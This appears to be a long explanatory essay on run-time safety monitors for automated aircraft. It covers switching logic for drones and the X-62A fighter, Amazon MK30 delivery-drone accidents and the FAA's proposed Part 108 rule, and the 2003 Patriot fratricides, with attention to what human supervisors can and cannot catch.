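To write this as a formula, let *x* be the drone's current state, *p* the planner's command, and *F* the model that predicts the next state. Then *φ(0) = F(x, p)* is the state after one step of the planner's command, and *φ(1), …, φ(N)* are the states that follow if the backup flies from there. *A* is the set of states within all the limits. *B* is a smaller set inside *A* in which the backup can keep the drone indefinitely. The switching condition is

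*send p if φ(0), …, φ(N − 1) ∈ A and φ(N) ∈ B; otherwise send the backup's command.*

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the same check in words. The check examines what happens if the complex controller is in charge for one more interval and the safety controller takes over from then on.

Suppose a drone is flying at 15 metres per second straight towards a geofence, the boundary it may not cross, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres to stop. When it is 40 metres from the fence, another second at full speed would leave it 25 metres away, so the monitor lets the command through. One second later, the same command would leave it 10 metres away, too close to stop, so the backup brakes at once and the drone stops 2.5 metres short of the fence.

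The proof that this works is a short induction. The drone starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe, and the monitor passes only commands that lead to another such state, so the backup can keep it safe at every step. The proof makes no assumption about the planner, so engineers can replace the planner without redoing the proof. However, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* stresses, the safety controller and the decision module must run correctly in every cycle.

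Even the backup doesn't have to be verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that verification. The system stores the last safe path the backup found, and the aircraft flies that path if the backup later fails to find a new one. One of the paper's case studies used neural networks to provably prevent collisions in groups of F-16s, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

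### The cost of caution

A safe monitor can still restrict a drone more than necessary. If its designers assume that the drone brakes at only 2.5 metres per second squared, the predicted stopping distance doubles to 45 metres, and the drone can no longer use a wide strip along the fence. More accurate predictions allow more freedom but need more computing during the flight. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) still treats this trade-off as the central difficulty in designing the switch.

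A route change also needs checks at several levels. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe a nested design for drones in which one monitor keeps the aircraft stable, another checks its guidance commands, a third checks that the waypoints are safe, and a fourth checks how the mission planner allocates tasks. Lockheed's software worked at the task-allocation level. A monitor that checks only for the fence would not detect that the Alta X had taken on more work than its battery allows.

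Limits can also conflict, as when a drone is about to hit a hill and cross a geofence at the same time. If separate monitors handle the two dangers, somebody has to decide before the flight which limit the drone should break first. The decision logic may, for example, deal with the hill first and let the drone cross the fence. A single system can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both dangers, but Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn that it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

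### From an architecture to a standard

The standards body ASTM published a standard practice for run-time assurance, F3269. The first version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), applied only to drones and was meant to help applicants give an aviation authority evidence that a drone with complex software would stay acceptably safe. The second version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems in general and offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving complex software safe at the design stage.

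This makes it possible to use software that wasn't developed to aerospace standards, including off-the-shelf products. The evidence of safety must instead come from the components around it. According to AI Standards Hub's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*, a safety assessment determines how rigorously engineers must develop the run-time assurance components. A monitor that keeps a drone away from a crowd would presumably need more rigorous development than one that keeps it away from an empty field.

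F3269 gives requirements and good practice for working out safe boundaries, but it can't supply the boundaries of a particular flight. An applicant who follows it still has to convince the authority to permit the flight.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The US Air Force has let AI fly a full-sized fighter within limits of this kind. Its Test Pilot School tests flight control software on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. In December 2022, developers loaded AI agents into the aircraft and flew it over several days, according to *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) by DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that ran the programme. Agents later flew the X-62A in dogfights.

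The trade publication The Air Current wrote that AI had control of the jet "sort of". The aircraft's safety trips, which engineers first proved in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft breaches one, the trips switch off the experimental software and the aircraft flies like an ordinary F-16 again, according to Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues. The testers also keep experiments well inside what the aircraft can physically do, so the safety pilot on board has room to recover.

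Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* states that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the AI stayed within every limit, because an automatic trip could have disengaged it without the pilot.

A safety trip ends the experiment. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler method on the X-62A that mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

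*command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command.*

The weight *λ* is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup can still keep it within the limits. For the geofence and altitude limits, the backup was a level 180-degree turn. In September 2024, the team flew 14 tests over five flights and told the pilot to try to break the limits. In one test, he tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet. The system kept the aircraft between them, and the pilot always had partial control.

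The aircraft bobbed up and down near the altitude limits while the pilot kept pushing against them. It also exceeded its acceleration limits by fractions of a *g*, even though the software kept its own commands within the limits, because the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model. Singletary also runs a company that sells this kind of safety software, so independent tests would be valuable.

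A human flew all 14 tests. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) had earlier replaced the pilot with a neural network in a simulation of the X-62A, and a related filter kept the simulated aircraft clear of the geofence and other aircraft. A network might issue rapid, erratic commands that a test pilot would never think of, so simulation is a poor substitute for flight-testing one, even though in theory the source of an unsafe command makes no difference.

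The X-62A's AI agents have since moved on to harder tasks. In *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an Air Force test pilot complained that the aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent then flew 27 intercepts against a real T-38 jet, using live data from an infrared sensor. The announcement does not give the number of failed attempts or how often the safety trips fired. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the flights' safety came from the AI and how much from the limits around it.

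### Three routes round a closed corridor

In a hypothetical case, a fire service sends a drone to film a warehouse fire. While it is on its way, the police close the river corridor ahead of it to make room for a helicopter. The drone has 60% of its battery left. Filming will use 10 percentage points, and each kilometre of flight uses 5.

The fire service has drawn a geofence and set a ceiling of 100 metres. It has also divided authority by battery level. The software may fly any route that gets the drone home with at least 25% of its battery, must ask the operator about a route that would leave between 20% and 25%, and may never fly one that would leave less. The planner finds three routes that avoid the corridor and stay inside the fence:

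| Route | Distance to the fire and home | Battery on landing | Highest point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4.6 km | 27% | 80 m | Accepted |
| Over the ridge | 4.0 km | 30% | 120 m | Refused |
| South | 5.6 km | 22% | 90 m | Referred to the operator |

The ridge route is the shortest and leaves the most battery, but it breaks the ceiling by 20 metres. A weighted score might let the spare battery make up for that. Singletary and colleagues avoid this by combining limits with a minimum:

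*h = min(h₁, h₂, …, hₙ).*

Each *h* is the margin to one limit, and it is negative if the aircraft has broken that limit. One broken limit makes the total negative, however large the other margins are.

The switching condition has only two outcomes, so the fire service had to add the option of asking a person. The drone uses battery while it hovers waiting for an answer. If hovering uses 4 percentage points of charge a minute, the south route would leave only 20% after half a minute, and the software would have to reject it from then on. The operator therefore has 30 seconds to answer. If she doesn't, the software can still send the drone along the north route, which would by then leave 25%.

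Hovering can keep a drone from crossing a fence, but only until the battery runs low, so the backup here has to end with the drone on the ground. The monitor must check at every step that the drone still has enough charge to get home. The route home must also avoid the closed corridor. If the stored route runs along the river, the backup would fly the drone toward the helicopter.

Closing the corridor can even remove the guarantee, because the proof assumed that the limits would stay where they were. If the police close it when the drone is 10 metres from its edge and flying at 15 metres per second, the drone can't stop in time, since it needs 22.5 metres. The fire service would need advance notice of closures, or a wide enough margin around any airspace that might close.

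### What the monitor cannot catch

Suppose the wind is blowing the smoke north. The drone takes the north route and films only smoke. The south route would have given it a clear view, but the software needed permission to take it. The mission fails even though the monitor enforced every limit correctly, because the limits don't require the drone to film anything useful. The operator could have caught the mistake by checking the wind, which is a good reason to show her the accepted route even when the drone doesn't need her approval.

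This limits what run-time assurance can do for planners built on language models, which can turn a plain-English request into a list of waypoints. Suppose such a model proposes 100 routes, of which 6 cross closed airspace and 10 lead to the wrong building. A monitor that checks routes against airspace limits would stop the 6 but pass the 10, as long as the wrong buildings were inside the fence. Anyone testing such a planner should count the two kinds of error separately, because the model's error rate alone would be a poor measure of the whole system's safety, and even a perfect safety record would reveal little about whether the drone went where people asked.

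The monitor also enforces whatever limits people give it, even if they are wrong. If the fire service copied its geofence from an old map, the drone might stay within a boundary that now runs through a hospital's helicopter approach. A 100-metre ceiling won't prevent a collision with a new 90-metre crane on the route unless somebody adds the crane to the map. More testing of the planner would not reveal either mistake, because neither is in the planner.

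Hobbs, Mote and colleagues warn that the guarantees are invalid when the real aircraft behaves significantly differently from the model used for prediction. In the example, a headwind that raised battery use from 5 to 7 points per kilometre would leave the drone with about 18% battery at the end of the north route, below the absolute limit. A monitor that kept checking the battery could send the drone home early, but only if it also updated its estimate of the power needed to get there.

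A false position is harder to deal with because every check the monitor makes depends on the drone's position. If the planner and the monitor share a satellite receiver, they share its errors. Auto GCAS stays off when its data are bad, but something has to detect the problem first. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues suggest checking that incoming data are reasonable. This would catch a reported position that jumps two kilometres in a second, but it could easily miss an error that grows by a metre a second. After 40 seconds, a drone that appears to be 25 metres inside the fence could be 15 metres outside it.

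## Delivery drones, their accidents and the proposed US rule

Amazon already runs a fleet of drones that fly with little human approval. Its current model, the MK30, has six propellers, takes off vertically and cruises like a plane at about 67 miles per hour. It drops a package of up to five pounds from about 13 feet above a customer's garden and flies back to base. Software controls the take-off, flight and landing.

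In August 2025, the FAA proposed a rule that would make such flights routine and no longer require a pilot for each one. The MK30's accidents help in assessing the proposal because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aircraft accidents, has established what several of the drones did and when.

### Shutting down in mid-air

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones fell within four minutes of each other at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) carries Bloomberg's account, based on NTSB documents. One drone had dropped its package at a dummy house and was coming in to land when its software cut the power to all six propellers at 217 feet. The other drone's software did the same at 183 feet. Both drones relied on lidar, a sensor that measures height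 by bouncing laser light off the ground. Faulty readings led the software to register a landing and switch off the motors, as it is meant to do once a drone is on the ground.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of one of the crashes was "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made their lidar more prone to errors in rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* disputes this, because the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. If there was no rain, the fault is more worrying, because Amazon couldn't avoid it by grounding the drones in wet weather.

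A supervisor could have done nothing once the motors stopped. A drone without power can't be steered, and an object dropped from 217 feet hits the ground in about 3.7 seconds. The four minutes between the crashes would not have helped much more. Even if a supervisor had guessed the cause immediately, a second drone with the same software was in the air and had to land somehow. The best available order was probably to send it to an empty field.

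Amazon's previous model, the MK27, guarded against this error with squat switches, two metal prongs under its body that the ground pushes in on contact. The software registered a landing only if two of the drone's three sensors agreed, so the lidar could not shut down the motors by itself. Amazon left the switches off the MK30. The company called Bloomberg's reporting misleading. It said it had replicated the switches' function in other ways and that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors.

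Requiring more evidence of a landing before cutting power can keep the propellers spinning longer on the ground, where they can injure someone. That danger was greater for the MK27, which Amazon designed to be able to land in customers' gardens. The MK30 normally lands only at its base, so its software can wait a few seconds for a second sensor to confirm the landing. This short delay does little harm on an empty landing pad and helps prevent the software from cutting power in the air, which is irreversible.

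Amazon paused its commercial deliveries in January 2025, though it said the crashes were not the main reason. It was concerned that dust near its Arizona base could also distort altitude readings. On 12 March, the FAA approved changes to the drone's altitude sensing, and deliveries resumed in April. Amazon says the drone now uses several sensor inputs, so that one bad lidar reading can't cause an accident, but it declined to describe how they work.

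Suppose each of two sensors falsely reports a landing once in 100,000 flights. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same flight once in 10 billion. If dust or a software update can mislead both at once, the second sensor adds very little protection. A pilot who misjudges a landing crashes one aircraft, but a software fault can affect every drone that has the update. In Pendleton, the same mistake destroyed two drones within four minutes.

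### The crane in Tolleson

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones on commercial flights from Tolleson, near Phoenix, hit the same crane about nine minutes apart. The times below come from the NTSB's factual reports, reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports as *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025).

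| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a building site |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the rooftops and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers raise the crane |
| 09:47:24 | The first drone leaves the base |
| 09:49:03 | Its data stop about 150 feet west of the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves the base |
| 09:58:04 | It starts to drop from about 200 feet |
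| 09:58:08 | Contact ends about 160 feet east of the crane, at about 60 feet |

The planned route was at about 200 feet, and the crane's operator estimated that his boom reached 197 feet, which left almost no room above it. He put the impacts at 150 to 165 feet, which doesn't match the height in the drones' data.

The software only had to keep following the route, which was safe when the ground crew checked it at 06:58 but unsafe about an hour later. Amazon's crews normally scanned twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so a crane that went up at 08:00 could stand for about four hours before the next scan.

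The MK30 also has its own sensors. According to FLYING, Amazon designed it to make a "safe contingent landing" when it meets an unexpected obstacle, by switching to vertical flight and scanning for a clear place to land. The first drone's data show no such attempt. It was still heading east at about 200 feet when the data stopped, roughly one and a half seconds from the crane at cruising speed. The second drone descended about 140 feet in four seconds. FLYING says it is unclear whether this happened before the impact, but the drone was flying east and its data ended east of the crane, so it had probably already hit the boom and was falling.

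A supervisor would have struggled to prevent the first collision without knowing about the crane. There was more time to prevent the second, because more than seven minutes passed between the end of the first drone's data and the second drone's departure. Someone who noticed that the first drone had vanished could have kept the second on the ground, which would have meant a late delivery. Software could have done the same with a simple rule that if a drone disappears, nothing else launches along that route until a person has found out why. The NTSB did not explain in its factual reports why the second launch went ahead, and by late August 2026 it had not published a probable cause.

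Amazon stopped its Arizona deliveries the day after the collisions and planned to resume them a day later (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*, Reuters). The company concluded that its system was not at fault and decided to add visual inspections for moving obstructions, according to the news aggregator Particle.news (*Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*). But the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, told the FAA that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes seemed to indicate "a systemic problem".

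Both could be right, depending on what counts as the system. Each drone may have worked as Amazon's engineers intended. But the operation also included a survey that was three hours old and a launch procedure that sent out a second drone after the first had disappeared. More inspections would shorten the time a new crane goes unnoticed, but only a change to the launch procedure would address the second collision.

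### Wires over back gardens

The accidents continued after Tolleson. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a delivery. The collision damaged its propellers, and the drone made a safe contingency landing. The FAA investigated, but the NTSB decided not to. In February 2026, another MK30 struck an apartment building in Richardson, Texas. Amazon said the drone was flying vertically at the time and that the company was looking for the cause, according to BGR's *Amazon Drone Failed Miserably And Crashed Into An Apartment Building* (2026).

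On 20 November 2026, a drone delivered shampoo to a house in Huntington Woods, near Detroit, and hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away. It lost a propeller and came down on the garage next door. Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage* quotes the customer, Jim Brennan: "All of a sudden, I realized it's under a wire." He saw the danger but had no way to stop the drone. *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable* (Javed and Schwartz, 2026) cites the head of an airspace company as saying that a pilot monitors these flights. That pilot would have needed to spot a thin cable on a screen in the few seconds before the drone climbed.

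Nobody was hurt in these three accidents. The FAA is investigating the Michigan crash, and Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) reports that the NTSB is too.

The drone got under the cable without touching it, so its approach path was also a safe way out unless something had moved. An operating limit that made the drone retrace that path might have prevented the crash even if its sensors never detected the cable. Amazon had already tested the MK30 with an obstacle overhead. In Pendleton in February 2025, its staff put a cart in the delivery area and deliberately flew another drone above the MK30 to test its climb after a delivery. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) on that flight classifies it as a collision that substantially damaged the aircraft.

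These accidents are rare relative to the number of flights. Amazon says its drones delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026 and make nearly 6,000 flights a day. The two crashes into buildings that year work out to one per 100,000 to 500,000 deliveries, if the press found them all. Amazon wants to deliver 500 million packages a year by drone by about the end of the decade. At the same rate, that would mean 1,000 to 5,000 crashes into buildings a year. Amazon will probably lower the rate, but it would have to lower it a great deal to keep the number of crashes from growing.

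### A company in place of a pilot

The FAA's rules were developed for aircraft with a pilot on board, so companies that want to fly drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) need individual permission. The Tolleson flights, for example, operated under Exemption 18601E. The proposed Part 108 would replace these individual permissions with standard requirements for deliveries, farming, surveying and other low-altitude work. The FAA (2025) describes its aim as a "predictable and clear pathway for safe, routine, and scalable" operations.

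Congress required a final rule within 16 months of the proposal, by 7 December 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations had held the final text since 10 July and had not released it by 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The final version may therefore differ from the proposal.

Part 108 would move responsibility for a drone flight from the pilot in command to the organisation that holds the permission to fly. The organisation would appoint an operations supervisor, who is in charge of all its drone flights. A flight coordinator watches over particular flights and can step in. The organisation would need one only if the manufacturer's instructions required it. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinator would need a pilot's certificate.

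This seems reasonable when one company builds a drone and another flies it. The manufacturer knows how much supervision its software needs, and the operator has to follow the instructions. But Amazon does both, so it would write the instructions that determine whether it has to pay someone to watch its flights. The FAA would still have to accept the manufacturer's declaration that the drone meets the required standards, so a lot would depend on how closely the agency examined the case for having no coordinator.

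Making the organisation responsible under Part 108 has the clear advantage of holding it accountable for decisions the remote pilot may not make. In Tolleson, the pilot probably did not decide how often crews scanned the rooftops or how high the route ran. The Swiss court similarly looked beyond the control room to the managers after Überlingen. The disadvantage is that an operations supervisor without a licence would depend entirely on the employer whose flights he or she might need to stop. A licensed pilot has a professional reason to refuse an unsafe flight, because the licence is at stake and no employer can restore it.

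### Three functions that replace the lookout

A pilot plans a route that avoids other traffic, keeps to it, and looks out for unexpected aircraft. Part 108 would assign these jobs to strategic deconfliction, conformance monitoring, and detect and avoid.

Strategic deconfliction happens before take-off. Each operator describes its flight as a series of blocks of airspace, each with a start and an end time, and shares them through a drone traffic management service. If *V* is a block, *s* its start time and *e* its end time, two plans conflict when

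*V₁ and V₂ overlap, s₁ < e₂ and s₂ < e₁.*

Suppose a delivery drone has reserved a block of airspace over a road junction from 10:00:00 to 10:00:40, and a survey drone wants to cross the same block from 10:00:30 to 10:01:00. The two would share it for ten seconds. If the survey drone leaves ten seconds later, they no longer overlap and neither has to manoeuvre. In practice, operators would want a longer delay to leave a gap between them.

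Conformance monitoring checks during the flight that each drone is keeping to its planned route and timing. If a headwind keeps the delivery drone in the junction until 10:00:55, the survey drone can no longer safely enter at 10:00:40. The service would warn both operators, and the survey drone could wait another 15 seconds. Without this check, the drones would converge while their plans still showed them apart.

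Both functions depend on operators sharing their plans, and the pilot of a crop duster or a medical helicopter may not have shared one. To avoid those aircraft, the drone needs a detect-and-avoid system, which combines equipment that senses other aircraft with software, such as ACAS sXu, that steers the drone clear of them. Aircraft with ADS-B Out, a transmitter that continually broadcasts their position, are the easiest to sense. Finding an aircraft that broadcasts nothing takes radar, cameras or microphones, which are heavier, more expensive and less reliable than an ADS-B receiver.

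The three functions cover most of what a pilot does about other aircraft, but they don't address cranes, cables or apartment buildings, which don't broadcast their positions. None of the MK30's accidents in commercial service involved an encounter with another operator's aircraft. Avoiding obstacles would still depend on the operator's surveys and the drone's own sensors, which failed in those accidents.

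### Steering without a stick

Part 108 would require "simplified user interaction". A person could give the drone a command such as hold, return or land, and software would carry it out, but nobody could fly it directly with a control stick. Many pilots dislike the idea of an aircraft that no human can take over when the software is wrong.

The FAA wants flights to be scalable, which explains much of the requirement. A company gains little from automating flights if it must keep a skilled pilot ready for every drone. Someone who oversees 50 drones can't fly one by hand without neglecting the other 49. They would also have little recent practice, and would be flying over a delayed radio link with only a camera view of the surroundings.

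The accidents suggest that a control stick matters less than its defenders think. It would not have saved the two drones in Pendleton, because their motors were off. An order not to take off would have been enough to prevent the second drone's accident in Tolleson. In Huntington Woods, a "hold" command before the climb would have left the drone hovering undamaged under the cable, although someone would have needed a way to get it out. In each case, the supervisor's lack of information or time was a bigger problem than the lack of fine control.

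However, accident records are a biased sample for this question, because when a remote pilot takes over and saves a drone, there is no crash and usually no NTSB report. The FAA could learn more by using operators' logs to examine how often pilots intervened manually, what would have happened if they hadn't, and whether a simple command would have worked as well. If, for example, "hold" and "land" would have dealt with 95% of the interventions, the FAA could use the other 5% to identify which commands manufacturers still needed to add.

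Choosing which commands to give a drone's supervisor is a serious design problem. "Return to base" is dangerous if the usual route back passes a crane, and "Land now" may be the worst possible command above a motorway. A supervisor who can't steer the drone manually can only choose from the options engineers built in beforehand, so the engineers need to imagine the emergencies in which each command would be harmful.

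### Who gives way

At present, a drone must give way to crewed aircraft. Part 108 would reverse this in some cases, and the reversal caused the most controversy. Ray (2026), in *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*, explains that drones would normally have right of way over a crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. They would have to yield if the crewed aircraft

- was broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative
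- was taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport
- was in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports
- was over an area in the highest of the FAA's population categories.

Under the proposed rule, a farmer flying an old aeroplane without a transmitter in open countryside would have to give way to a delivery drone.

The argument for this rule is that a drone would need radar or something similar to avoid every aircraft that isn't transmitting, and small drones might not be able to carry it. Fitting a transmitter in the aeroplane would be cheaper, and the rule would give pilots a reason to do so. Few crewed aircraft fly below 400 feet for long, so the burden would fall mainly on pilots who do, such as crop sprayers.

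The farmer probably can't see the drone. Suppose he is flying at 50 metres per second and an MK30 is approaching at 30. If he spots it at 400 metres, which is optimistic for a small aircraft seen head-on, he has five seconds to recognise it and turn away. The drone may not sense him at all. If the pilot who should turn under a right-of-way rule doesn't see the other aircraft, the rule can't prevent a collision and would mainly determine who was to blame afterwards.

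Commenters also told the FAA that the exceptions would confuse pilots, since a short flight could pass through several areas with different rules. More than half of the original comments concerned right of way, according to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*. In January 2026, the FAA reopened the comment period for two weeks to ask about alternatives to ADS-B Out. The most promising compromise is a cheap portable transmitter that a pilot could clip into any cockpit. Drones could not detect an aircraft whose pilot forgot to charge the transmitter, but they could detect nearly all others, so the FAA could require drones to yield to nearly all aircraft.

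Ryan reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft. This is a serious criticism because the rule relies heavily on detect and avoid. The FAA can reasonably reply that waiting also has drawbacks, since companies are already expanding under exemptions that differ from one operator to the next. That supports having a common rule, but it doesn't show that this rule's arrangements for silent aircraft are good enough.

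### Who would answer for the crane

If the Tolleson collisions had happened under Part 108 as proposed, Amazon would have been responsible for both. The company chose the height of the route, scheduled the scans and launched the drones. The FAA could have acted against Amazon's permission to fly without first showing that a particular pilot had been careless. Amazon also built the aircraft, so it might have faced product liability claims over the sensors.

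Others would have good defences. A traffic management service that had kept the two drones nine minutes apart would have done its job, because it is responsible for air traffic, which doesn't include cranes. The crane's operator could point out that US rules generally require builders to notify the FAA only of structures taller than 200 feet, with lower limits near airports, and that he estimated his boom's height at 197 feet.

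Within Amazon, the operations supervisor would have to explain the second launch. A flight coordinator might share the blame, but only if Amazon's instructions for the MK30 had required one. Otherwise, it might have been nobody's job to notice that the first drone had disappeared. Conformance monitoring should have detected the loss within seconds, more than seven minutes before the second drone took off. Whether that signal would have stopped the launch depends on what Amazon's software and staff had to do in response. The FAA could remove this uncertainty by requiring operators to suspend flights along a route whenever a drone disappears from it.

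## Threat ranking tied to a weapon: Patriot in 2003 and a Swedish test in 2026

Amazon lost two drones because of faulty height readings, and a comparable error in an air defence system can kill an aircrew. Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and ballistic missiles, entered service in 1984 and can launch its missiles without human approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

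### From radar track to launch

According to the US Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), Patriot protects important sites and troops from airborne threats at almost any height. A battery has a radar, launchers and a truck-mounted control station. AFCENT, the US air command for the Middle East, says three people work in the station, one of them handling communications.

The radar follows each object as a track. Software classifies the track by comparing its flight path and other characteristics with stored criteria for aircraft and various kinds of missile. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically.

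The software then determines which tracks are hostile and threatening, and ranks them in the order the battery should engage them, according to *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*. How threatening a track is depends on what the battery is defending. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that in 2003 Patriot crews held their fire against six Iraqi missiles because of where the missiles were going to land.

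In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if the operator orders it to (action by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless the operator stops it (action by exception).

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system from the early 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. He considers automatic fire reasonable for Safeguard, given the alternative, but Patriot covers lower airspace, where tracks are more numerous and harder to tell apart. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

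That changed in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles during the Gulf War. Engaging a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to take part in each one, so crews switched to automatic mode. Hawley writes that the Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war and began to rely on automatic mode too much.

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 17,900 feet. The Patriot battery's software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

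The RAF's board of inquiry found a long series of failures. The table draws on the official summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado |
| Encrypted IFF | The Tornado did not reply, probably because of a power failure |
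| Unencrypted IFF | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Cockpit warning | Some power failures might not trigger it, and the crew did not know their IFF had failed |
| Contact with headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so messages went by radio through a neighbouring battery |
| Return routes | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries |
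| Decision to fire | The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system |

These safeguards were not fully independent. The missing communications equipment left the crew without a wider picture of the airspace, and the board thought it might also explain the missing IFF codes. Loading the codes might not have saved the Tornado, because if the power failure had disabled its whole transponder, the aircraft could not have answered an unencrypted query either.

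Ranking made the classification error worse. FlightGlobal reported that the newly trained crew was monitoring up to 50 tracks. The Tornado would have been among the least urgent if it had been classified correctly, but it was misclassified as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery, so it appeared to threaten the crew's lives.

Sources disagree on how long the crew had to decide. The board put it at about a minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, such as the track's first appearance and its classification as a missile, but neither source explains the difference. The crew might have been able to ask the neighbouring battery about the track if they had a minute, but could hardly have read the screen in ten seconds.

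The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had learned to engage early, and its rules of engagement allowed it to fire in self-defence. The board found that the crew had followed those rules, but that the rules were too weak to protect a friendly aircraft. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

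### The F/A-18

After losing the Tornado, commanders tried to make sure somebody took a second look before a battery fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until a person returned them to ready. In effect, this added a consent step to a system that would otherwise fire unless a person stopped it.

The arrangement failed within two weeks. According to Hawley, a battalion's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile, and the officer in charge of the engagement gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure. The first available launcher fired, and its missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

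The launch therefore required approval, but the officer who gave it did not realise he was approving anything. A better design would have separated the order to prepare from the order to fire, as most people would expect from those words.

Accounts differ on what the operators saw. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Hawley believes that electromagnetic interference produced a false track at an empty position, and that the Patriot missile, which has its own seeker, looked for a target there and found the F/A-18 nearby.

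If Hawley is right, a better IFF system might not have saved the pilot, because the track the crews were judging was not his aircraft. Agreement between several crews would also have been weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same interference could have misled them all.

The Army's investigators recommended reprimanding the officer, on the grounds that he could have aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the investigators, who had months to study the evidence, were judging with hindsight a decision the officer had seconds to make.

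People can make this kind of mistake without automation. In a third incident during the invasion, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

### Why supervisors could not supervise

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that alertness was only part of the problem. Over some 20 years, the Army had turned operators into supervisors without redesigning the job or preparing people for it.

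Operators had to know when the software was likely to be wrong to overrule it sensibly. The Army had seen Patriot misclassify tracks in a series of operational tests, but it did not include those results in the operators' training or procedures. Developers assumed that crews would make up for the software's mistakes, and nobody tested whether they could.

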